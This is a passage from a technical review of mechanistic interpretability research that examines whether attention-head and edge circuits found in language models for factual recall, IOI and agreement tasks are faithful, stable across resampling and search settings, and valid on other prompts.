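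When the attribution method was also improved, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on the same agreement tasks. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's ability to choose the right verb. SAE circuits with the same performance were no smaller, and neurons, unlike SAEs, leave no reconstruction error. But this test ablated only MLP neurons and kept the attention heads running, whereas the IOI test kept the MLP layers running.

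Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas study with neurons in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They found small sets of neurons that represent steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons' activity changed the model's answer. So the intermediate step doesn't seem to be a product of Anthropic's transcoder. The result is more encouraging for neurons as a unit of analysis than *Fact Finding*, although explaining how a model uses the knowledge that Dallas is in Texas is a different problem from explaining how its weights store it.

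Marks et al. and Arora et al. compared features with neurons, not with whole heads, so we can't tell from their results whether a feature circuit for recalling capitals would be smaller or more faithful than a list of heads and MLP layers. The results do show that circuit size depends heavily on the unit and the attribution method, so calling a circuit "sparse" means little without specifying both.

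The circuits in weight-sparse models come closest to being small, tested and fully labelled. They were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Replacing everything outside a circuit with averages preserved performance on the task, and ablating the circuit severely reduced performance. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses two MLP neurons and only part of one attention head, so even here a whole head would be too coarse a unit. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them.

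These sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The tasks also follow simple rules, and the researchers chose which circuits to interpret manually based on how simple they looked. Factual recall may benefit less from sparsity because, if Nanda and colleagues are right about memorisation, even a sparse model might need a long list of connections to store a thousand unrelated facts.

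## Whether the same circuit is found again

Even a carefully tested and labelled circuit usually comes from one search on one set of prompts. Rerunning the original code on those prompts checks whether the reported numbers are right. A more demanding check is to repeat the search on new prompts about capitals and see whether it finds the same heads. Even if it returns the same five heads every time, the model may contain other circuits that would do equally well, and the search may always select the same one. Two searches could also return different heads although the model handles both sets of prompts in the same way.

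### Rerunning the code

Rerunning an experiment mostly catches ordinary mistakes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the effect of a single edge in GPT-2 small varies from prompt to prompt. In the text, they describe their main plot of these effects as an IOI result, but in the caption and appendix they label it as Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a date range with a later year. The caption is almost certainly right, because the appendix has a separate plot for IOI. They found the same pattern in both tasks, so the mistake matters little, but running the code would show which task the plot came from.

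Software can also change a result. Bayat Makou and colleagues switched from the original code for the automated search ACDC to another implementation because the original's scores broke down on Pythia models. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, had a problem with KL divergence, a common measure of how far two sets of predictions differ. In Pythia-160M, rounding turned some tiny probabilities into exact zeros, which made the divergence infinite, so they relied on other scores. In either case, someone who knew only the method's name could easily get different numbers.

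A successful rerun uses the same prompts, so it repeats any chance bias in the sample. If the original fifteen countries happened to make a particular head look important, the rerun will too.

### An effect averaged over prompts

Patching measures a head's effect on one pair of prompts, but a claim about recalling capitals covers a great many pairs. The relevant quantity is the population effect, which is the average of the single-prompt effects over the whole range of prompts that the claim covers. In the notation used for patching, the population effect of a component $c$ is

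$$\mu_c=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M(x;a_c(x'))-M(x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the pairs of clean and corrupted prompts come from. The part in brackets is the effect of noising $c$ on one pair. Nobody can run every possible prompt, so researchers average over a sample and use the result as an estimate of $\mu_c$.

The list of heads can change with the sample. In this invented example, each number is the drop in logit difference after noising a head.

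| Prompt about | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Italy | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Spain | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Japan | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.2 |

If the circuit can include only one of these heads, a researcher who uses all four prompts will choose A, while one who uses only Italy and Japan will choose B. The average also describes Head A poorly, because A matters a lot for two countries and hardly at all for the others.

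Méloux and colleagues found that the effects of real edges vary a lot across prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when they measured effects exactly, by patching, and often exceeded the mean when they estimated them with EAP, the gradient method. They conclude that finding a stable circuit from a limited sample is precarious.

An effect that varies between prompts can still be estimated fairly accurately. If its standard deviation is half its mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But a search ranks edges by their average scores and has to cut the ranking off somewhere, so a change of a few per cent can move an edge near the cutoff in or out of the circuit. If many edges have similar scores, as we should expect when a mechanism is additive, the circuit can change considerably even though every average is fairly accurate.

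The population effect also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompts. Méloux and colleagues added noise to the token vectors in GPT-2 small at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5, and different edges became important as the noise grew. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. A head's population effect for recalling capitals is therefore defined only for a specific set of prompts and a specific corruption.

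### How much two circuits overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Suppose two searches each return 20 edges, and 14 of these are the same. Together the circuits contain 20 + 20 − 14 = 26 different edges, so the Jaccard index is 14/26, or 0.54. This is lower than the 70% of each circuit's edges that are shared, but far above chance, because two random sets of 20 edges from the roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 small would usually share none.

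Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To simulate chance variation in the choice of prompts, they used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. A large bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. They repeated the search on 100 such samples and compared every pair of circuits. The average Jaccard index was 0.561. It was 0.790 when they instead generated new datasets for the same task, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

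Reusing the old prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones does, which seems odd. The results for each task and model help explain why. "Error" here is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
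| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |

Méloux and colleagues attribute the low overlap under bootstrapping to sampling noise. Noise is probably part of the cause, but it doesn't easily explain on its own why Llama's IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in one experiment and 15% in the other. The experiments may have differed in something else, such as the number of prompts. Comparing 0.56 with 0.79 therefore doesn't reliably show that circuits change less under rewording than under resampling.

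In four of the eight bootstrap results, the circuits also gave a different answer from the model on about two-thirds of the prompts or more. When circuits fail to reproduce the behaviour, disagreement among them is evidence about the search method, not about how the model does the task. GPT-2 small's circuits were more faithful and more stable, and on subject-verb agreement the search returned the same edges every time. Factual recall was not one of the tasks, so no comparable figures exist for it.

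Changing the search settings had a larger effect than changing the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each result with the median circuit of the seven. On Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 edges. Another configuration, which combined the scores with a median instead of a sum and took its replacement values from corrupted prompts instead of an average, returned 10 edges. The Jaccard index was 0.086, or three shared edges. The difference in size explains part of this low score, because a 10-edge circuit can't score above 10/28, or 0.36, against a 28-edge one. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was better on this measure.

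On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, where circuits of nine and six edges shared one edge. The circuits on this task disagreed with the model on most prompts, so the result mainly shows that the method didn't work well.

The choice of edges still follows a pattern. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of them. The most common edge, found in 91.5% of circuits, runs from the layer 10 MLP to the output, and the next most common runs from the layer 9 MLP to the layer 10 MLP. The Jaccard index gives every edge equal weight, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery.

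They suggest that researchers report the average overlap over at least 100 bootstrap samples and treat 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two 20-edge circuits would need to share at least 18 edges to reach that threshold. Only one of the eight bootstrap results in the table meets it. They stress that the threshold is tentative. It can test only reliability, because EAP's errors tend to go in the same direction from prompt to prompt, so a search could leave out the same important head a hundred times and still score 1.00.

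### Steadier searches

One reply to these results is that a better method would find more consistent circuits. Wu and colleagues propose a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by a gradient averaged over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. CEAP instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change that occurs in that step, then adds up the products:

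$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\big)$$

Here $x^k$ is the input at step $k$ of $K$, and $a^k$ is the activation at that step. The methods give different results when an activation changes quickly in one part of the path and slowly in another. In this invented two-step example, each cell in the middle columns is the gradient times the change.

| Edge | First step | Second step | True effect | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
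|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 3 | 0 × 1 | 6 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 6 |
| B | 1 × 2.5 | 1 × 2.5 | 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 |

Edge A has the larger effect, but EAP-IG ranks B first because it spreads A's change evenly over both steps, when most of that change happens while the gradient is 2. Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's scores always rank the branches correctly, and that EAP-IG's scores may not. In a transformer, later components respond to earlier ones, so the proof supports the method but doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in a real model.

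They tested both methods on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful. So part of the instability comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. But four samples give only six pairs of circuits to compare, and Méloux and colleagues recommend 100 resamples.

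*Certified Circuits* uses a different procedure, which works with any search method. It deletes each prompt with a fixed probability, runs the search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component that the search selects in nearly every run goes into the circuit, and one that it almost never selects stays out. The procedure abstains on any other component, which is also left out.

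The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, no decision to include or exclude a component would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to $r$ prompts and repeated the procedure. The number of permitted edits is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting a prompt, $\tau$ is the share of runs that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. The standard settings for image models are 0.6 and 0.95, which give $r=1$, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Raising the deletion probability to 0.99 gives $r=59$, but each search then has only about 1% of the data to work with.

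An early version covered only image models, but the published version also includes GPT-2 small. With EAP-IG as the underlying search, the certified circuits for IOI and Greater-Than matched the model's answers with 58% and 75% fewer edges than the ordinary circuits. The test most relevant here used image models. The researchers searched for circuits for objects in typical photographs and again in unusual ones, and the certified circuits from the two searches generally overlapped more than the ordinary circuits did.

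The guarantee covers only small edits to one dataset, not a new set of prompts, a different search method or the possibility of a second circuit. Abstaining may also cause problems if the model has redundant components. Suppose two heads can each bring "Paris" to the last token, and the search selects only one per run, each in half the runs. The procedure would drop both because neither is selected consistently, even though any working circuit needs one of them.

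### Different edges, same behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with little overlap must work differently. They used a copying task in which the model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to continue with the sixth. They sorted the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They drew three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions and ran ACDC on each set in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

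The circuits differed a great deal, especially in the largest model, where the Jaccard index averaged 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches on the same band. Yet a circuit was about as accurate on another set of prompts from the same band, with 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on the set used to find it across the five models.

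Edges that appeared in only one condition didn't act as if they were specialised for it. When the researchers added these edges to those shared by all five conditions, accuracy in the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as in the condition where the edges were found. Adding random edges had almost no effect. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token of one prompt with that from a prompt in a different band. In the four larger models, the answer followed the inserted values at least 94% of the time, so these models seem to represent rare and common words in the same way for this task.

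The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. The asymmetry didn't recur on subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

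Keeping only the edges that every search finds is not a good way to find the real circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions had only 14% of the accuracy of the full circuits. In the four larger models, using the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by requiring all five. The model apparently has several routes for the same information, and each search keeps some and prunes others, so requiring every search to agree discards too many of them.

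A more lenient test would have hidden this. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including connections that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, keeping all these connections raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, from about 12% to about 97%. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points. A list of heads doesn't specify edges, so researchers who test one usually have to keep all the heads' connections. Success may therefore depend on routes that they would never have included in a circuit.

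A failure to find specialised circuits could also mean that the tests can't detect them. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list of word pairs. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the search and transfer tests detected the difference. The two rules differ much as IOI and factual recall do, so this is a good control for work on either. However, small models trained for the purpose may separate the rules more cleanly than a large language model does.

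### Whether a new template means a new circuit

Wu and colleagues interpret low overlap differently. They took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in several templates (sentence patterns with gaps for nouns or names), and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that had almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group shared many. They also found that circuits depended on the template in IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal" because nobody can try every template.

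Most of this evidence is about overlap, which Bayat Makou and colleagues have shown to be a poor guide to what circuits do. But their study doesn't refute the claim, because they changed the words of the prompt and kept its form, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the form, and an overlap near zero is far lower than 0.37. The templates for subject-verb agreement also differ in which noun the next verb should agree with. In "The authors near the guard", it is the first noun, but in "The authors that the guard", it is the second. A model could apply one rule for agreement and still need different heads to find the right noun.

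Researchers can decide between the two interpretations by testing a circuit found with one template on another. In one case that points towards a real difference, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. A single case can't establish how often this happens. For recall, a researcher could find a circuit with "The capital of France is" and, without searching again, test whether it still produces "Paris" for "France has its capital in". If it does, two lists with few edges in common would be weak evidence of two mechanisms.

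Training a model with very few nonzero weights doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues examined Gao and colleagues' sparse models, which were trained on Python code, and found that different templates still had different circuits. Overlap between templates increased as the models became sparser, but overlap between unrelated tasks increased by a similar amount, so each component may just have been used for more tasks.

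Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would avoid assuming that a human category such as "capitals" corresponds to one mechanism. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, so researchers would need an independent way to decide whether two prompts engage the same circuit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method for this exists yet.

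### Several routes to one fact

The most direct evidence that the circuit for factual recall is not unique comes from Hochman and colleagues, who studied which layers have to process the subject of a prompt. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model answers with "German".

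They first locked the subject by taking the vector at its position after a given layer and copying it to that position in every later layer, so that the subject got no further processing. The earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the answer "German" is where the model has processed the subject enough to answer. On average, this was after layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, although for some facts it was as late as layer 20.

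They then isolated a path through the earlier layers. Only the layers on the path process Merkel's vector, and each passes its output directly to the next layer on the path. The skipped layers receive values from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The search begins with the subject's token vectors and at each step skips as many layers as possible without losing the correct answer. For Merkel, jumping to layer 5 made the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserved the correct answer, and from there the path could continue to layer 8.

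The first search required the path to end no later than the layer found by locking. When Hochman and colleagues dropped this requirement and searched again, they found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The new paths were longer, averaging about ten steps in both models, and ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, they could also build a working path by joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other.

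These percentages may understate how many routes exist, because the search always takes the largest possible jump and leaves most combinations of layers untested. But a path counts as an alternative if it differs from the original at all, so the two may share layers. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the subject's own earlier vector instead of values for Bill Gates, the alternative paths ended about three or four layers later.

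Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses the deeper layers to enrich the subject in an ordinary run. These layers may be left over from training, or they may contribute only when an intervention disables the usual layers, much as backup heads do in self-repair. The experiments show that more than one set of layers can support the same answer, but not that the model normally recalls the fact in two ways. Even the shorter path is one that works under intervention, and it may differ from the path the model takes without one.

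The units are also whole layers, including all their attention heads and MLPs, and the interventions apply only at the subject's position. The heads that bring the attribute to the last token run normally. A model could therefore have several ways of enriching "France" and only one set of heads that extracts "Paris", or the reverse.

A researcher who has found five heads for recalling capitals could look for another set by excluding those heads and running the search again. If another set passes the same tests, it is wrong to call the first five "the circuit". To find out whether the second set also contributes when the first is intact, the researcher would have to measure both sets in the unmodified model and then ablate them separately and together.

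## Whether the result holds on other prompts

Even if every search on prompts like "The capital of France is" returned the same five heads, and no other set performed as well, the result would only apply to prompts of that form. Calling the heads a circuit for factual recall also requires evidence that they still matter when the prompts change.

### What a fact prompt can vary in

A prompt about a fact can change in at least eight ways, and each could bring in different heads.

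| What changes | Example | Why other heads might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Japan instead of France | Some heads serve only some subjects, like the one in Pythia-2.8b that extracts only basketball |
| Relation | The official language instead of the capital | Different heads may extract different attributes |
| Wording | "The capital city of France is called" | The heads that read the relation meet other words |
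| Order | "France has its capital in" | The subject comes before the relation |
| Language | "La capitale de la France est" | The tokens differ in both the question and the answer |
| Format | "Q: What is the capital of France? A:" | The last token is no longer part of a sentence about France |
| Length of the answer | "New Delhi" | The model has to finish a name as well as choose one |
| Difficulty | Micronesia instead of France | The model met the fact less often in training |

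Word order matters because the vector at each token can't include information from later tokens. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "France" can already contain information about the word "capital". In "France has its capital in", it can't, so the model has to add facts about France to that vector without any information about which fact the prompt requires.

A researcher who puts 500 countries and provinces into "The capital of X is" has tested 500 subjects but only one wording. More subjects make the average for that wording more precise, but they don't show how much the result varies between wordings. If the heads failed on a fifth of all reasonable wordings, a researcher who tested one randomly chosen wording would miss the problem 80% of the time, however many subjects they used. With ten randomly chosen wordings, they would miss it only 11% of the time.

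Most studies also keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. This is sensible, since you can't trace the recall of a fact the model doesn't know, but it limits the claim to facts the model knows well enough to produce in that wording. The filter can remove most of a dataset. GPT-2 small correctly completed only about 500 of the 8,346 statements in one collection. Filtering also excludes cases where recall starts but the model gives another answer, and some of the correct answers that remain are lucky guesses.

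### A remembered fact against a false statement

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can answer "Apple" from memory or copy "Google" from the first sentence. They built 10,000 of these prompts from CounterFact, using only single-token answers, and GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one on 96% of them.

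They used direct attribution to find the heads that favour each answer. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, made up almost 70% of the attention heads' total contribution in favour of the true answer. Both attend to "Google" and lower its score, but do little to raise the score of "Apple". Wang and colleagues had called the same two heads Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit, so their function isn't specific to facts.

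Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention from the last token to the false answer by five. The share of prompts on which the model ranked the false answer above the true one fell from 96% to 50%. They described this as improving factual recall, and the two heads appeared to determine which answer ranked higher.

This intervention strengthens the heads, whereas ablation removes their contribution. It can also push them well outside their normal range. Attention weights normally sum to one, but multiplying a weight of 0.5 by five gives 2.5. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Both results indicate that the heads help the true answer by suppressing the competing one. The plain prompt "iPhone was developed by" contains no "Google" to suppress, so neither result shows that these heads recall who made the iPhone.

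### What the replication found

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and confirmed most of the findings. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, attention layers again influenced the competition between the true and false answers more than MLP layers did, and a few late heads had most of the effect. The heads that favoured the true answer again did so by lowering the false answer's score. But in Pythia-6.9B, the true answer did not score highest at the subject's position, contrary to the original account.

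They also found an error in the data. The original paper states that the model completes every statement correctly when the prompt doesn't include the false version. GPT-2 small did so on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 of 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B. On nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the fact the model was supposed to recall was not its top prediction.

Dotsinski and colleagues assembled 6,098 prompts that did meet the criterion, and multiplying the attention by five had almost the same effect as before, so the error doesn't explain the main effect. They then replaced "Redefine" with other opening words and, in a separate test, turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table gives GPT-2 small's true answers as a percentage of its true and false answers combined.

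| Prompt | Normal attention | Attention multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Assess" | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| "Verify" | 4.3% | 42.7% |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

The intervention worked with every opening word, but the gain ranged from about 29 percentage points for "Fact Check" and "Review" to 44 for "Validate". Changing one word that seems irrelevant to the fact can therefore change the measured effect by about a third.

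Phrasing the prompt as a question had a larger effect than any change of opening word. Even with normal attention, the model gave the true answer about half the time, perhaps because it could no longer repeat the earlier sentence. This improvement is about as large as the one the intervention produced on the original prompts, though the comparison isn't exact because the 4,329 question prompts covered a somewhat different set of facts.

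The figure of 94% is misleading because it leaves out prompts on which the model gave neither the true nor the false answer. Multiplying the attention by five cut the number of false answers from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, or from 50% to 64% of all prompts. On the other 1,403 prompts, the model said something else. We should expect this if the two heads suppress "Google" and the rest of the model has to produce "Apple".

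The effect also depended on the topic. Dotsinski and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the original GPT-2 prompts into 26 categories. Two categories, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics", contained over half the prompts. After the intervention, true answers outnumbered false ones in these two categories and in "Internet and Telecom". In every other category, the model still mostly gave the false answer, and the heads that contributed most differed slightly.

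Nearly all the prompts in the two largest categories ask which company makes a product, and the product's name usually starts with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The model can copy the right answer from the prompt, so these prompts don't test factual recall. Prompts about entertainment more often ask for a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, which the prompt doesn't reveal.

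We can't yet conclude that each topic has its own heads, because the categories also differ in which relations they contain, how hard the facts are and how often the prompt gives away the answer. Dotsinski and colleagues also describe this analysis as using the original 10,000 prompts, many of which had failed the filter. If GPT-2 small doesn't know an actor's citizenship, suppressing the false answer can't make the model produce the true one.

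They also tried 228 prompts from another collection, MQuAKE, where the intervention had less effect in most categories. They call these results tentative, and in some categories the numbers are tiny. In "Computers and Electronics", the count went from two true and seven false answers to eight true and one false. (In Llama 3.1 8B, intervening on the leading heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.)

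### A head that works for capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied the same kind of conflict using only capital cities. In each prompt they stated a false capital, for example that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others, which gave almost 63,000 prompts, including some with alternative names.

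In Pythia-1.4b, the researchers found a "memory head", L15H7, that favours the remembered capital. They multiplied what this head reads from the prompt by −0.7, which reverses its contribution. Answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%. The researchers had chosen the head and the factor using only 200 prompts, so most of the combinations of country and false capital in the test were new. The countries came from the same list.

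The result also held for both well-known and obscure countries. The model normally relied more on memory for countries that appear often in its training data, but with the head reversed, it took the answer from the prompt at about the same rate for both groups. Strengthening the head instead had a much weaker effect, raising the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, since MLP layers also seem to store facts.

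Yu and colleagues then applied the same head and factor to CounterFact, with prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". This time, remembered answers and answers from the prompt both became less common, and invalid answers became more common. They think the head is specialised, because its weights mainly promote geographical words.

That explanation is plausible, but the relation and the format both changed. The capital prompts ended with a question, while the CounterFact prompts were unfinished sentences. CounterFact also includes geographical facts, and testing those separately would show whether the head fails on unfinished sentences or on other kinds of fact. On this evidence, L15H7 strongly affects answers to questions about capitals when the prompt contradicts the model's memory. The paper's title refers to factual recall in general, but its limitations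 section says the results don't support general statements about what individual heads do.

### The same heads doing different work

Experiments on IOI show that a list of heads can carry over to new prompts even when the explanation of what those heads do does not. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the published IOI circuit on stories that repeat both the correct name and the wrong one, much like those Wang and colleagues had used to mislead the full model. If the explanation were right, the circuit should fail on these stories.

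| How often each name appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit still found the right name, and on the last set of stories its logit difference was more than twice the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which is to replace everything outside the circuit with averages. This also removes the paths through which the heads that detect repetition would detect the second "Mary". They detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit always suppresses John. In the full model, one of the heads involved divides its attention between the two names.

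When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the two kinds of altered story, they found all the original heads again. Between 85% and 92% of the edges were also the same, and the differences were additional connections from the input. The heads therefore generalised, but the published connections and the simple procedure did not fully explain how. A researcher who looked only at the circuit's accuracy would miss this and conclude that the circuit generalises perfectly.

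Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found something similar by extracting a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. The circuits clustered by prompt structure, and heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. In a comparison of four languages, the models reused components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. If recall works the same way, five heads might matter for both "The capital of France is" and "La capitale de la France est" but respond to different information in each. Recall may work differently, though, because IOI requires only copying.

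Wu and colleagues found that templates can have almost separate circuits. That finding is easier to reconcile with these results if we distinguish heads from edges, because two circuits can contain the same heads and still share few connections. Wu and colleagues also point out that many studies average edge scores over several templates, assuming that one circuit handles them all. Adding templates to a search therefore doesn't test whether the same circuit works for each one.

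### Failures that an average hides

A circuit can also match the full model well on average but fail on a small group of prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement values, then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

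For the IOI circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. In many of the worst cases, one person gave another a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The dataset contains only eight different objects, so others may cause unseen failures. The circuit for picking a later year diverged less, averaging 2.09 with a maximum of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's.

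This test was harsher than the usual one, in which the replacement prompt differs only in the names. The place and object could differ too, which may account for part of the divergence. Still, a set of heads for capitals could also fail on particular kinds of prompts, such as those about Australia and other countries whose best-known city isn't the capital. A study should therefore report results for its worst groups of prompts alongside the average.

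Adding up scores across token positions can hide important edges too. In an invented example, an edge contributes +3 at "France" and −3 at "is". Most automatic searches would add these scores, get zero and discard the edge. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on IOI in GPT-2 small. Letting scores from different positions cancel out changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when the scoring stayed the same and the sample of prompts changed.

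Their solution is to score each position separately. They first divide each prompt into labelled spans, because prompts vary in length, so that "France" and "the United Kingdom" can both count as the subject. The resulting circuits needed far fewer edges to match the model. But the spans have to come in the same order in every prompt, so the method can't pool "The capital of France is" with "France has its capital in". Researchers would have to search each order separately and compare the results. That is probably wise anyway, since the vector at "France" contains different information in the two cases.

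### Transfer that proves too little

On new prompts, breaking a behaviour is easier than producing it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied how GPT-Neo-125m recites passages from its training data, looking for one circuit that starts a recitation and another that continues it. The circuit they found for continuing has only 14 edges, 0.04% of the total, and a faithfulness of 0.98 for stopping recitation and 1.00 for restoring it.

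When Lasy and colleagues tested the 14 edges on starting a recitation, these scores fell to 0.41 and 0.38. By contrast, a circuit of 141 edges for starting a recitation worked almost perfectly for continuing one. The small circuit's near-perfect score was therefore weak evidence about memorisation in general, and Lasy and colleagues doubt that this circuit captures the complete mechanism.

They found the circuit using Wikipedia text and also tested it on other kinds of text. On ordinary web pages, corrupting the 14 edges reduced the share of correctly recited tokens from 90.5% to 4.5%, but restoring only those edges in a corrupted run raised it from 5.2% to only 23.8%. The drop is weak evidence because many kinds of damage can stop a model from reciting a passage, whereas restoring the passage requires the right information. Similarly, if ablating five heads identified for recalling capitals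 also stops the model from naming currencies, that is weak evidence that the heads recall currencies. It would be more convincing if patching in the heads' outputs from a prompt about Japan made the model answer "yen".

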